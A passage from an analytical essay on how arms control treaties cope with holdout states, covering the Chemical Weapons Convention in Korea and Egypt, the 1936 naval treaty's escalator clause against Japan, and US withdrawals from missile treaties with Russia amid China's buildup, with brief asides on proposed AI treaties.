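American negotiators had wanted these restrictions in order to put pressure on rogue states, but in 1997 they would apply to the American chemical industry if the Senate rejected the treaty. The industry was the country's largest exporter, by Biden's account, and Paul Wellstone of Minnesota put the possible loss at as much as $600 million in sales. A letter against the treaty, also printed in the Congressional Record, called the likely effect "fairly modest", since most trade in chemicals would go on as before. Both could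 be true, because $600 million was a small part of the industry's sales but enough to make its companies lobby for the treaty.

The device resembles the Montreal Protocol's ban on trade with non-parties. It works best on states that trade a great deal and have no strong wish for the weapon, as was true of the United States in 1997. North Korea trades little and strongly wants the weapon, and a country that makes its own ingredients loses little when others stop selling them. The CIA similarly concluded that the convention would not have hindered Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released sarin in the Tokyo subway in 1995, because the cult bought its chemicals inside Japan. The agency thought the rules would make chemical weapons harder and costlier for terrorists to acquire, but that a determined group could get round them.

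Trade restrictions can therefore lower the chance that a new holdout gets the weapon, but they come too late for one that already has it. (Some draft AI treaties would deny advanced chips to non-parties on the same principle.)

### South Korea destroys its own stockpile

Seoul, a city of more than nine million people, is within range of North Korea's artillery, while the United States is an ocean away. South Korea also had chemical weapons of its own. If any country had good reason to keep chemical weapons because a neighbour outside the treaty had them, it was South Korea.

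South Korea ratified the convention on 28 April 1997, four days after the US Senate approved it and one day before it took effect. It declared its chemical weapons to the OPCW, and in July 2008 it became the second country, after Albania, to finish destroying its stockpile. The government has never publicly acknowledged the weapons, and at its request the OPCW referred to South Korea in its reports only as "a State Party".

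Because of this secrecy, South Korea had no public debate like the Senate's. If officers or officials argued for keeping the weapons, they did so in private, and the government has not published its reasons for giving them up. Indirect evidence suggests that South Koreans have little interest in getting them back. Prominent politicians openly call for nuclear weapons to match the North's, and most respondents in opinion polls agree with them. There has been no comparable campaign for chemical weapons, although they would be much easier and cheaper to make.

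In place of chemical weapons, South Korea has relied on a 1953 defence treaty with the United States and tens of thousands of American troops on its soil. The United States withdrew its nuclear weapons from the peninsula in 1991 but still promises to defend the South with nuclear weapons if necessary. South Korea's own conventional forces are far better equipped than the North's. Its soldiers train in masks and protective suits, and its cities hold civil defence drills. In the 2010s it added missile defences and a declared plan to strike the North's leadership with conventional missiles in answer to a nuclear attack. These additions can't explain the decision to disarm, which came earlier.

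The American commander in Korea, General John Tilelli, also supported the convention. William Cohen, the defence secretary, who had just visited the country, reported that Tilelli expected the treaty to reduce the chemical threat to his troops. Strom Thurmond of South Carolina objected in the Congressional Record that North Korea had not signed, so American ratification would do nothing about the weapons those troops faced. Thurmond was right about the North's existing weapons, but staying out would have done nothing about them either. Membership did bring South Korea one small benefit, the right under Article X, which holdouts lack, to ask for help against a chemical attack or the threat of one.

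There was a serious military argument for keeping gas. Troops in masks and rubber suits tire quickly and shoot badly. If only one side uses gas, it can choose the time and place, sparing its own soldiers most of that burden. An army that can retaliate with gas forces its enemy to suit up too. General Norman Schwarzkopf, who commanded the coalition in the Gulf War, said his greatest fear there was that troops would get stuck in a gap in the Iraqi defences while artillery rained chemical weapons on them.

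The argument is weaker in Korea than it looks. An attacking army has to cross the ground it has contaminated, so its troops need protective suits even if the defender doesn't use gas. South Korea and the United States can also hit the North's guns, airfields and headquarters with precise conventional weapons, which do more damage than gas does to an army that has masks. A long exchange of gas would favour North Korea, because it has fewer exposed civilians than South Korea, whose capital is near the front line.

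### The four premises in Korea

The first premise, that the holdout can get the weapon, holds almost completely. Nobody knows the size of North Korea's arsenal, but even one much smaller than the defence ministry estimates would be dangerous. The second premise, that the weapon could do great harm, also holds, because a chemical attack on greater Seoul could kill thousands of people even if the defence went well.

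The argument fails at the third premise because a chemical arsenal would add little to what South Korea already has. Biden's account shows that chemical weapons had this limitation as early as the First World War. German troops gained a real tactical advantage when they first released chlorine on a large scale, near Ypres on 22 April 1915, but the Allies had gas masks within eight days. For the rest of the war, gas was less effective than artillery and machine guns. It still terrified soldiers and injured them horribly, but it never again gave its user much chance of winning by surprise.

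Some invented numbers show how much depends on this premise. Suppose that the North's weapon is certain (p = 1), that it could cause a loss of 100, and that leaving the treaty would do harm equal to 5. If masks, allies and the threat of retaliation by other means remove 60 percent of the loss, adding gas would have to raise that to more than 65 percent. If they remove only 30 percent, adding gas would have to raise it to more than 35 percent. Poor defences alone therefore don't justify a chemical arsenal, because gas must still prevent more additional loss than the harm done by leaving the treaty. The Senate's 1997 finding that American and allied troops were badly prepared for a chemical attack was a reason to buy better masks.

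The fourth premise fails too, though we hardly need to consider it. A South Korea that returned to making nerve gas would anger the ally it depends on, face the trade restrictions itself, and give the North an excuse for its own arsenal. It would also gain little by hurrying, because the convention allows withdrawal on 90 days' notice and a country with a large chemical industry could rebuild a stockpile if the threat changed. South Korea has lost little by waiting, since North Korea has had its weapons for decades without gaining a decisive advantage from them.

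South Korea and the United States could tolerate a well-armed North Korea outside the Chemical Weapons Convention for nearly thirty years because they had good protection against gas and better weapons to retaliate with. Tolerating a holdout would be much riskier if members had no comparable protection against its weapon.

### Egypt's refusal

Egypt has a different reason for staying outside the Chemical Weapons Convention. It has long said that it will not join until Israel, which most governments believe has nuclear weapons, joins the NPT. Egypt itself joined the NPT in 1981. Egyptian forces used mustard gas and phosgene in Yemen in the 1960s, and Egypt has never opened its sites to the OPCW, so it is uncertain how much of that capability survives.

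Egypt refuses to join the Chemical Weapons Convention because Israel is outside the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and has nuclear weapons. The first two premises easily hold for Egypt, since Israel's bombs could destroy Cairo, but the third fails because gas would not protect Egypt from a nuclear attack. A chemical arsenal would also be a poor substitute for a bomb as a deterrent, since Israel has issued gas masks to its population and has one of the world's best missile defences.

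The refusal makes more sense as a bargaining position. Egypt gives up little by staying out, because the trade restrictions cover a narrow range of chemicals, and its signature is one of the few things it can offer in exchange for Israeli concessions. Israel has not accepted the offer in more than thirty years. The other Arab governments that once made the same link have since joined the convention, Syria last, leaving Egypt alone in this position. Israel has its own reason to delay, since its officials have said that ratification depends on the security of the region, and Egypt's not having signed affects that security.

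Egypt and Israel can therefore each cite the other as a reason not to join. South Korea avoided this problem by joining without waiting for the North. It also had a nuclear-armed ally, which Egypt lacks, so Egypt's caution is more understandable. But joining would barely change Egypt's position against Israel's nuclear arsenal.

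## Naval limits in the 1930s: a clause for answering Japan

The 1936 naval treaty limited the size and guns of warships, but its escalator clause let the parties build bigger ships if a country outside the treaty did so first. They had Japan in mind, and they used the clause in 1938. The Chemical Weapons Convention has no such clause, so a government that wants to answer North Korea's chemical weapons with its own has to leave the convention or break it.

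### Japan leaves the Washington treaty

The first limits came from the Washington treaty of February 1922, in which the United States, the British Empire, Japan, France and Italy agreed to stop competing in capital ships, the battleships and battlecruisers at the centre of every large navy. The treaty allowed the United States and the British Empire 525,000 tons of these ships each, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each (*Conference on the Limitation of Armament*, Foreign Relations of the United States, 1922). No new ship could exceed 35,000 tons or carry guns with a bore of more than 16 inches. The United States, the British Empire and Japan also agreed not to fortify many of their Pacific islands. This partly made up for Japan's smaller share, because an American fleet crossing the ocean would have few defended bases.

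Many Japanese admirals never accepted that share. According to a 2010 article in *Naval History*, a magazine of the U.S. Naval Institute, Prime Minister Osachi Hamaguchi argued in 1930 that without a compromise Japan would face an arms race it could not win. Hamaguchi got a second treaty approved, but a gunman shot him six weeks later, and opponents of the limits gradually took control of the navy. On 29 December 1934 Japan gave two years' notice that it was ending the Washington treaty. Its ambassador explained in a note, *The Japanese Ambassador (Saito) to the Secretary of State*, that Japan wanted to abolish the ratios between the fleets. It asked instead for a "common upper limit" for the three largest navies. Britain and the United States refused, and on 15 January 1936 the Japanese delegates walked out of the next naval conference. American and British leaders were fairly calm, since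 they expected to win any race that followed.

### How the 1936 treaty dealt with an outsider

The United States, France and Britain, with several British dominions and India, signed a new treaty in London on 25 March 1936. The treaty, given in full in the New Zealand General Assembly's *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament* (1936), set no limits on total tonnage. A party could build as many battleships as it could afford, so long as each was no more than 35,000 tons, but it had to tell the others its building programme every year and report a new ship's dimensions, speed and guns at least four months before laying the keel.

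The parties could therefore answer a larger Japanese fleet with larger fleets of their own and stay within the treaty. A larger type of ship was harder to answer because it could carry heavier guns and thicker armour. In December 1936 the American ambassador in Tokyo reported in *The Ambassador in Japan (Grew) to the Secretary of State* (Grew 1936) that naval attachés there thought Japan might build a 50,000-ton battleship, which could make existing ships obsolete and so make Japan's navy equal in quality.

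The treaty had two provisions for this. One, in Article 4, lowered the maximum gun calibre from 16 inches to 14. The limit would go back to 16, without anyone having to prove anything about Japanese ships, if any of the five Washington powers had not agreed to the change by 1 April 1937 at the latest.

The other was the escalator clause, Article 25, which worked in four steps:

1. A state outside the treaty authorises, builds or acquires a capital ship, aircraft carrier or submarine that exceeds the limits.
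2. A party that thinks its security requires a departure from the limits notifies the others, stating exactly what it proposes and why.
3. The parties consult, and try to keep the departures to a minimum.
4. Three months after the first notice, every party may depart from the limits until the treaty expires at the end of 1942, unless they have agreed otherwise.

Each party could depart only "to the extent" that it considered necessary, but it was its own judge of that. One party's notice also freed all the others. They still had to send one another the details of each ship before laying its keel, so the treaty would go on supplying information even after its limits had risen. The three months cost them little, since a battleship took several years to build. (For an AI treaty with an adjustable limit on computing power, Finke suggests four months' notice of withdrawal.)

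### 1937: the gun limit rises

In January 1937 Britain prepared to tell Japan that all the other main naval powers, including Germany, Italy and the Soviet Union, had agreed to limit guns to 14 inches, with an exception for two Soviet ships. According to *The Secretary of State to the Ambassador in Japan (Grew)*, a telegram from Hull, the American secretary of state, Britain would also ask Japan to do nothing that would make others invoke the escalator clause "and so bring the whole Treaty system to the ground". Japan replied that it opposed limits on types of ship without limits on numbers. The foreign secretary, Anthony Eden, told Parliament that Japan had formally declined the 14-inch limit on 27 March (Hansard, 1937).

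So the maximum returned to 16 inches. In June the United States asked the other Washington powers again whether they would keep to 14 inches. In July it announced that its two new battleships would have 16-inch guns. Britain kept 14-inch guns for the five battleships it was building, because it had already ordered the guns and a change would have delayed the ships. The Spectator's *The 16-inch Gun* (1937) pointed out that bigger guns need bigger ships, and doubted that 35,000 tons would be enough for guns above 14 inches. American designers did fit nine 16-inch guns into each ship, but they had planned the armour to withstand 14-inch shells.

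This provision was easy to apply, because everyone could see whether Japan had agreed. But Japan's refusal was poor evidence of what it was building. The Poverty Bay Herald's *Mounting Big Guns* (1937) reported that Washington did not take the refusal as a sign of guns larger than 16 inches, since Japan was rejecting all naval limits until it got parity. The rule also let one country outside the treaty decide the limit for everyone. Condition 30 would have given North Korea a similar power over American membership of the Chemical Weapons Convention. The result would have been far worse, because the naval powers kept their treaty and its gun limit rose by only two inches.

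### 1938: the tonnage limit rises

After the Washington treaty expired, Japan no longer had to tell anyone about its new ships. By February 1938, Eden told Parliament, there were "persistent and cumulative reports" that Japan was building, or meant to build, capital ships and cruisers beyond the treaty's limits (Hansard, 1938). One member of Parliament asked about battleships of 43,000 tons, and Time magazine mentioned 46,000.

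On 5 February Britain, France and the United States asked Japan for assurances that the reports were false. The British note, quoted in the Manawatu Standard's *Text of Notes* (1938), warned that Britain would have to assume they were true unless it received a satisfactory reply by 20 February. Japan refused a week later. Its reply called the request unfair because it implied that Japan was violating treaties it had not signed, according to *Naval Building*, a newspaper report in the New Zealand archive Papers Past. Japan was right that those treaties did not bind it, but Article 25 applied to a ship over the limits even if building it violated no treaty.

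The parties could not prove that such a ship existed. France had not been able to confirm it, and on 8 March Hull wrote in *The Secretary of State to the Chargé in the United Kingdom (Johnson)* (Hull 1938) that there was "no completely convincing evidence". Hull thought Article 26 was legally safer. It covers other changes of circumstances, so it required no proof of an oversized ship, but it lets a party change only its building programme for the current year. In a later telegram, *The Secretary of State to the Ambassador in the United Kingdom (Kennedy)*, Hull agreed to use Article 25 and proposed saying that Japan's silence left the parties no choice but to accept the reports.

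Silence can be weak evidence, as it was when Iraq obstructed inspectors in the 1990s. Japan's silence was somewhat stronger evidence, because its ambassador in London had privately asked what assurances would make escalation unnecessary. *The Chargé in the United Kingdom (Johnson) to the Secretary of State* records the Foreign Office's answer. Japan would have to state that it was not building ships outside the limits and had no present intention of doing so, and give figures for its largest ships and guns. It could have received similar information in return. A government with nothing to hide would have lost little by agreeing, although Japanese naval circles justified the refusal on the grounds that a country with a weaker navy needs secrecy.

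At the end of March Britain and the United States gave notice under Article 25. The Americans wanted to be free to choose both size and guns, and Hull had said that they had "no intention whatsoever" of accepting a new upper limit. The British wanted a limit, even a high one. *The Ambassador in the United Kingdom (Kennedy) to the Secretary of State* reports that at a meeting on 12 April Admiral Lord Chatfield called the delay in setting one extremely embarrassing, because Britain's naval agreements with Germany and the Soviet Union contained similar limits and Britain had to give both governments a definite answer.

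France was more worried about its neighbours than about Japan. Its foreign minister promised in *The French Minister for Foreign Affairs (Paul-Boncour) to the American Ambassador* that France would keep to the old limits as long as no continental European power exceeded them. The French did not know that Germany's *Bismarck* and Italy's *Littorio*, both officially 35,000 tons, were in fact about 41,000 tons and already exceeded the limits.

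After the consultations, the three powers reached a compromise and on 30 June 1938 signed a protocol that raised the limit to 45,000 tons and left guns at 16 inches. Duff Cooper, the minister responsible for the navy, told Parliament that this was higher than Britain wanted but the lowest figure the parties could agree on (Hansard, 1938). Britain would keep to 40,000 tons for the time being and hoped the other European powers would too. Germany signed a similar protocol the same day, which incidentally brought the *Bismarck* within the limits. The Soviet Union followed in July and Italy in December.

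### What Japan was building

Japanese designers had started work in 1934 on what became the *Yamato* class, while the Washington treaty still bound Japan. The navy laid the *Yamato*'s keel in November 1937, four months before Hull complained about the lack of evidence. Builders worked behind screens, and official papers understated the calibre of the guns. The finished ship far exceeded even the raised limits.

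| | Maximum or actual tonnage | Maximum or actual gun calibre |
|---|---|---|
| Washington treaty, 1922 | 35,000 | 16 inches |
| London treaty as signed, 1936 | 35,000 | 14 inches |
| After Japan's refusal, 1937 | 35,000 | 16 inches |
| After the protocol of June 1938 | 45,000 | 16 inches |
| *Yamato* | about 64,000 | 18.1 inches |

The parties matched their response to the rumours about Japan's ships, and those rumours were much too low. The best information had come early, in Grew's December 1936 telegram, which also reported a British claim that Japan was testing 18-inch guns, but the parties kept the gun limit at 16 inches in 1938. When a treaty ties its members' response to what an outsider builds, the outsider can keep that response small by keeping its weapons secret. Members may also raise their limits in response to a weapon that does not exist.

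The escalator clause made such errors less harmful because it reduced C, the cost of defecting. Britain and the United States could plan bigger battleships and still keep the other limits, the exchange of information and the agreements with Germany and the Soviet Union. But a lower C also makes matching a weapon attractive in more cases. In the earlier invented example of a likely weapon and good defences, matching the weapon was worth 4.5 and C was 10, so the party stayed in the treaty. If an escalator clause cut C to 3, the party would do better to match the weapon. Such a clause may therefore save a treaty from collapse while making its limits easier to abandon. It also shifts some of the burden to other members, as France found when British and American worries about Japan threatened to loosen the limits that Germany had accepted.

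Japan's secret gained it little. The *Yamato* entered service in December 1941, and the first American battleship built to the new limit, the *Iowa*, in February 1943. The Americans had other new ships in the meantime. They completed ten battleships between 1941 and 1944, six of them designed for the 35,000-ton limit, while Japan completed only two of the *Yamato* class. American carrier aircraft sank both, the *Musashi* in October 1944 and the *Yamato* in April 1945. The 1936 treaty had limited the size of aircraft carriers but not their number, and it had not limited aircraft at all. Few admirals in 1938 would have risked their fleets on it, but with hindsight the third premise of the argument for defection was weak, because the parties had better ways to counter a giant battleship than building one themselves.

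### Restraint or handicap

The treaty was due to last until the end of 1942, but Article 24 let a party at war suspend its obligations, and the others could then suspend theirs. The treaty effectively lapsed when war broke out in Europe in September 1939, only fourteen months after the protocol, so the new limit had little time to restrain anyone.

According to the U.S. Naval Institute article, historians generally agree that the naval treaties, taken together, improved relations between the powers and reduced defence spending, but that navies kept competing in ship design and in preparing for battle. The article also cites the historian Stephen Pelz, who saw the failure to keep Japan in the system in 1936 as the start of a race that led to Pearl Harbor. On that view, the trouble came from losing Japan, and an escalator clause could do little about that.

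Critics have long argued that the limits handicapped the countries that obeyed them. American naval officers told the Senate in 1930 that that year's treaty would weaken them against Japan. But Congress had been unwilling to pay for all the ships the treaties allowed. In the 1920s it authorised eight large cruisers but at first funded only two. A lack of money restrained the American navy more than the treaties did until Franklin Roosevelt began building up to the limits in the 1930s.

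Britain has a stronger case that the 1936 treaty hurt it. Navy General Board, a naval history blog, calls the limits of 14 inches and 35,000 tons the main problem for British battleship plans that year. Because Britain ordered its guns before Japan's refusal was final, its five new battleships had smaller guns than the new French, German and Italian ones. The disadvantage was real but not crippling. The Spectator had argued in 1937 that beyond a certain gun size, rate of fire and the number of guns in a salvo matter more. In May 1941 one of the five, *King George V*, helped an older ship with 16-inch guns wreck the *Bismarck*. Japanese aircraft sank another, the *Prince of Wales*, that December, which bigger guns would not have prevented.

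Some evidence suggests that the 45,000-ton limit restrained the United States, which had wanted no limit. It designed the *Iowa* class to that figure, and after the treaty lapsed it planned battleships of about 60,000 tons, though it never built them. The treaty doesn't fully explain the size of the *Iowa* class, because the ships also had to fit through the locks of the Panama Canal.

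## Missile treaties between two powers when a third is arming

The 1936 naval treaty had an escalator clause, which let its parties respond to an outsider's buildup without leaving the treaty. The American and Soviet missile treaties had no such clause. When other countries built missiles, the United States could accept this, get Moscow to agree to an amendment, or withdraw. The Chemical Weapons Convention would still bind 192 states if South Korea left, but a treaty with only two parties ends when one withdraws. If the United States leaves a treaty with Russia because of North Korea or China, it therefore frees Russia from the treaty's limits too.

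The United States has left two missile treaties with Russia at least partly because of states outside them: the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty in 2002 and the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty in 2019. A third, New START, expired in February 2026, and American officials cited China's growing arsenal as a main reason for not extending its limits.

### The ABM Treaty and the rogue states

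The ABM Treaty of May 1972 barred the United States and the Soviet Union from defending their whole territory against long-range ballistic missiles. The rationale was that a country with effective defenses might strike first, expecting to stop the weakened retaliation, and that its rival would build more missiles to overcome those defenses. A 1974 amendment limited each side to one site with up to 100 interceptors.

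On 13 December 2001 George W. Bush gave Russia the required six months' notice that the United States would withdraw from the ABM Treaty. The stated reasons all concerned states and groups outside the treaty. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Withdrawal From the ABM Treaty* reprints Bush's remarks, which cited terrorists and rogue states, and the diplomatic note. In the note, the United States invoked the supreme interests clause because various states and other groups had, or were seeking, weapons of mass destruction, and some of the states were developing long-range missiles. The United States did not accuse Russia of anything in the note, and Bush praised Vladimir Putin's cooperation.

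The rogue states, though, were not holdouts in the strict sense, because they weren't building the nationwide missile defences that the treaty forbade. They were building missiles, and those defences were the obvious protection against them. In the Korean case, by contrast, the Chemical Weapons Convention forbids gas but permits masks. The missile treaty did permit the threat of retaliation, a single defended site, defences against shorter-range missiles, negotiation and, in an emergency, bombing a missile before its launch.

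American intelligence agencies published their view of the threat that same month in the National Intelligence Council's *Foreign Missile Developments and the Ballistic Missile Threat Through 2015* (2001). The table compares their estimates with later events.

| Country | Missiles in 2001 | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| North Korea | Hundreds, with ranges up to 1,300 km; one or two nuclear weapons | Taepo Dong-2, able to reach parts of the US, perhaps ready for a flight test | The Taepo Dong-2 failed in 2006; first test of an intercontinental missile in 2017 |
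| Iran | Some with a range of 1,300 km and a few hundred short-range ones | Test of an intercontinental missile or space rocket likely in 2005–2010 | Satellite launch in 2009; no intercontinental missile test by 2015 |
| Iraq | "Probably" a small hidden force of Scud-type missiles | Most agencies thought an intercontinental missile test unlikely by 2015 | Searchers found no Scuds after the 2003 invasion |
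| China | About 20 able to reach the US | 75 to 100 warheads aimed mainly at the US by 2015 | About 290 warheads by 2019, most unable to reach the continental US |

According to Boese in *Bush Announces U.S. Intent to Withdraw From ABM Treaty*, Senators Joseph Biden and Carl Levin objected that the Joint Chiefs of Staff considered a long-range missile attack the "least likely" threat to the country. The intelligence estimate also rated an attack by other means, most likely by terrorists, as more probable than a missile attack, because those means are cheaper, more reliable and can hide who sent the weapon.

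The senators also argued that the treaty did not yet stand in the way of any test the United States needed. Just over a week before the announcement, with the treaty still in force, the Pentagon had intercepted a long-range missile in a test, as PBS (2001) reported. Biden doubted that the threats met the supreme interests standard, but admitted that this argument would not stop a president. (Finke counts the ABM exit among the controversial uses of withdrawal clauses, and recommends one for an AI treaty largely because a non-signatory might develop frontier AI.)

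Amending the treaty was also a possibility. Putin said that Russia had been ready to modify it, but that the Americans would only discuss leaving it together. Donald Rumsfeld, the defence secretary, more or less confirmed this when he said they had spent "the better part of the year" looking for a way to withdraw jointly. Putin's offer deserves some suspicion, since Russia had refused in 2000 when the Clinton administration asked for an amendment to allow a site in Alaska. But relations were much warmer by late 2001, and Washington never tested the offer.

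### What the interceptors could do

When the ABM Treaty lapsed in June 2002, Bush (2002), in *Statement on Formal Withdrawal From the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty*, set the aim of building defences against "limited missile attacks". Work on silos in Alaska began within days. The Pentagon installed the first interceptors in 2004 and the 44th in 2017, with 40 in Alaska and four in California. The treaty had allowed more than twice as many, but only at a single site and not for defending the whole country. In tests planned in advance, the interceptors have hit their targets a little more than half the time.

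Suppose that each interceptor has an even chance of hitting, that one failure doesn't make another more likely, and that the operators fire four at each incoming missile. Each missile then has a 1 in 16 chance of getting through. Forty-four interceptors are enough for 11 missiles, and the chance of stopping all 11 is (15/16)^11, or about 49 percent. Decoys, or a flaw that all the interceptors share, would lower that chance. The defense is therefore worth having against a country with two or three missiles, but much less useful against one with twenty. North Korea showed at least ten intercontinental missiles in a single parade in February 2023.

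Bush's supporters can fairly say that the threat was real and that a shield begun in 2017 would have come too late. Putin had insisted that rogue states were never likely to have strategic missiles, and he was wrong about North Korea. But the United States could have waited at least a few years after 2001 and pressed Russia for an amendment in the meantime, with little loss of protection.

Russia reacted mildly at first. Putin called the withdrawal "mistaken" but said that it did not threaten Russia, because Russia could already overcome any such defence. The day after the treaty ended, Russia declared that it was no longer bound by START II, a 1993 treaty that would have banned land-based missiles with multiple warheads but had not yet come into force. Russia still has such missiles. In 2018 Putin unveiled a nuclear-powered cruise missile and a nuclear torpedo, both designed to evade missile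 defences, and presented Russia's new weapons as a response to the American withdrawal.

China said little in 2001, and Colin Powell, by then secretary of state, insisted that the shield was not directed at Beijing. But China still had reason to worry, because only about 20 of its missiles could reach the United States. If a surprise American attack destroyed 15 of them, the 44 interceptors would have to stop only five. Working from Chinese-language sources, Zhang (2026) argues in *China's Nuclear Buildup* that fear of such an attack, backed by missile defense, was the main cause of China's recent expansion. China's arsenal has grown from about 290 warheads in 2019 to an estimated 620, and since 2020 the country has built some 320 silos for intercontinental missiles.

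The US exit from the ABM Treaty doesn't fully explain China's buildup. China had been modernising its missiles since the mid-1980s, and Zhang dates the decision on the size of the new force to 2015–16, after Beijing had come to see the United States as its main adversary. China also worried about American weapons that can destroy missiles on the ground, which the ABM Treaty never limited. Even so, if Zhang is right, the partial defence that the United States gained against a few North Korean missiles gave China a reason to build hundreds of its own.

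### The INF Treaty: Russia's violation and China's missiles

Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed the INF Treaty in December 1987. It banned ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, whether nuclear or conventional, and the two countries destroyed 2,692 of them. China was not a party to the treaty and could build as many as it liked. In 2017, Admiral Harry Harris, the American commander in the Pacific, told Congress that China had more than 2,000 ballistic and cruise missiles, about 95 percent of which would have violated the treaty had it been one.

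Russia complained about countries outside the INF Treaty before the United States did. In 2007 Putin said it would be hard to stay in the treaty while Russia's neighbours acquired the kinds of missiles it banned, and the two governments jointly invited other countries to join, but none of the important ones did. Russia stayed in the treaty but developed a banned cruise missile, the 9M729, which the United States first declared a violation in 2014.

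The United States gave two reasons for leaving the INF Treaty but based its formal case only on Russia's violation. When Donald Trump announced on 20 October 2018 that the country would withdraw, he cited both that violation and the disadvantage of being bound when China was not, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Withdrawal from the INF Treaty* (2019). On 4 December, Secretary of State Mike Pompeo declared Russia in material breach and gave it 60 days to return to compliance. He announced the withdrawal on the same ground on 1 February 2019, according to a note by the American Society of International Law. On 2 August, the day the withdrawal took effect, *Statement From Secretary of Defense Mark T. Esper on the INF Treaty* (2019) called it "a direct result" of Russia's violations.

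The United States could probably have cited China's missiles as the "extraordinary events" that justified withdrawal, as it had cited rogue states' missiles in 2001. But leaving because of China would have been much harder to defend in Europe. NATO's foreign ministers strongly supported the finding that Russia was in breach, and the alliance later held Russia solely responsible for the end of the treaty. Even Japan, which is within range of China's missiles, called the withdrawal "undesirable" and worried about an arms race.

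Pompeo's ultimatum implied that China alone was not reason enough to leave the treaty, since he offered to stay if Russia complied. Trump had set a different condition in October, when he told reporters that he would build the missiles unless both Russia and China agreed not to. Russia did not comply, so neither position was tested. In January 2019 it offered to display the 9M729, but the Americans replied that inspecting a missile could not show how far it flies, and demanded its destruction. They were right that the missile broke the treaty, and in 2025 Ukrainian officials reported that Russia had fired it at Ukraine, in one case from more than 1,200 kilometres away.

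### Ships, aircraft and launchers on land

The treaty had never limited missiles on ships, submarines or aircraft. The Congressional Research Service reported that critics of the withdrawal thought those missiles were enough to deal with China. They pointed out that the United States has little land within range of China but easy access to the open ocean. They also saw no need to copy China's arsenal, because American missiles would not be aimed at Chinese missiles. Supporters answered that missiles at sea or in the air cost more and are easier to destroy than mobile launchers on land, and that the navy's ships already had too much to do.

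Both sides had a point, but the launchers that supporters of withdrawal wanted had to be based somewhere. Reif and Bugos report in *U.S. Withdraws from INF Treaty; Missile Tests to Begin This Month* that the Pentagon had asked for nearly $100 million to develop three new missile systems. Esper said he wanted missiles in Asia soon, but Australia's prime minister promptly ruled out hosting them. The United States tested a ground-launched cruise missile that August and a ballistic missile in December, but it did not send a launcher for missiles of the newly allowed range to Asia until April 2024. The army's Typhon system went to the northern Philippines for an exercise and stayed there afterwards. It can fire Tomahawk cruise missiles about 1,600 kilometres, far enough to reach the Chinese mainland. A full battery holds 16 missiles, while many American destroyers have 96 launch cells each, though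 they need some of those for air defence.

The pace was still slow in February 2026. That month DiNanno (2026), the under secretary of state for arms control, described American missiles of this range as "near deployment" in *Note verbale dated 6 February 2026 from the United States Delegation*. Meanwhile, China had kept building missiles. The Pentagon estimated China's intermediate-range ballistic missiles, the longest-range class that the treaty covered, at 80 to 160 in 2019 and about 500 five years later.

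After the American notice, Putin suspended Russia's participation too and ordered new missiles, but promised not to deploy them in Europe or Asia unless the United States did so first. The promise may never have covered the 9M729, since Russia denied that the missile had the forbidden range. In November 2024 Russia fired a new intermediate-range ballistic missile, the Oreshnik, at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro. In August 2025 it declared that the promise no longer applied, citing American deployments that included the Typhon launcher in the Philippines. The United States had sent the Typhon there with China in mind, but it gave Russia a pretext to deploy missiles in Europe.

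In terms of the earlier inequality, China's missiles gave the United States something to gain by leaving the INF Treaty, and Russia's violation reduced what it would lose. The gain was small, because ships and aircraft could already do much of what the new launchers would do. If Russia had been obeying the treaty, the United States would have given up a working ban in Europe for a few missile batteries in Asia, which looks like a poor exchange. But by 2019 Russia was already breaking the ban, so there was less to lose. That violation was a respectable reason to leave even without China's missiles, which would have been a weak reason by themselves, especially as leaving did nothing to limit them.

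### New START and China's build-up

New START, which the United States and Russia signed in 2010, limited each to 1,550 deployed warheads and 700 deployed long-range missiles and bombers. The two presidents used its only permitted extension in 2021. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, which left the treaty without inspections, but said it would keep to the limits. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026. Neither side broke an obligation by letting it expire, but the United States had a choice, because Putin had offered in September 2025 to observe the limits informally for another year. *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty* (Liang, 2026) reports that Trump said this sounded like a good idea, then let the date pass without a formal answer.

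The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) notes that China has never been party to any limit on strategic nuclear arms. *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) estimated its arsenal at about 600 warheads in July, slightly below Zhang's figure, and the Pentagon expects more than 1,000 by 2030. The day before New START expired, Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, said that true arms control was "impossible" without China. *The End of New START Requires A More Coherent Approach* (Kimball, 2026) quoted and criticised his remark. DiNanno called China's unlimited and secretive build-up "the crux of the problem".

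China explains only part of the American position. DiNanno also complained about Russia's thousands of shorter-range nuclear weapons, and about the cruise missile and torpedo that Putin had unveiled in 2018, none of which New START covered. Trump told the *New York Times* in January that he would like China in a new treaty but "would do a deal with Russia without the Chinese". It also seems unlikely that China's arsenal made one more year of restraint dangerous. At expiry the United States had more than 1,550 warheads deliverable on nearly 700 missiles and bombers, according to the Arms Control Association's *The End of New START and What's Next?*. That was several times what China had.

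The longer-term difficulty would arise in any two-party treaty with equal limits. Russia wants an arsenal equal to that of the United States. If the United States wants to match the Russian and Chinese arsenals combined, it and Russia can both get what they want only if China has no warheads.

The problem is easier if Washington aims only to have enough weapons left after an attack to devastate either rival, because that number depends on how well its submarines and other forces survive, not on its rivals' combined warheads. It is harder if American planners also want to destroy China's missiles in their silos. At two warheads each, 320 new silos would require 640 warheads, or 41 percent of the New START limit. According to Zhang, China is expanding its arsenal to counter an American force able to do this, so adding those warheads would probably lead China to add more.

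DiNanno gave the opposite explanation, that China took advantage of American and Russian restraint to expand. This is consistent with the timing, since most of the growth came while New START was in force, but it explains the 1980s poorly. The superpowers then had tens of thousands of warheads and showed little restraint, yet China stopped building once it judged that it could strike back at Soviet cities. Zhang's explanation fits both periods better, although Chinese officials have an obvious interest in blaming the United States.

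The end of New START also released Russia from the treaty's limits. Its foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, said in February 2026 that Russia would keep to them only as long as the United States did. Rose Gottemoeller, the chief American negotiator of New START, warned the Senate that if the United States began a build-up, Russia could add warheads to its missiles faster. An American build-up aimed at China could therefore leave the United States facing more Russian warheads as well. *Three Truths About the End of New START*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, is more hopeful, arguing that the treaty's expiry need not bring an arms race and might open the way to a better kind of arms control.

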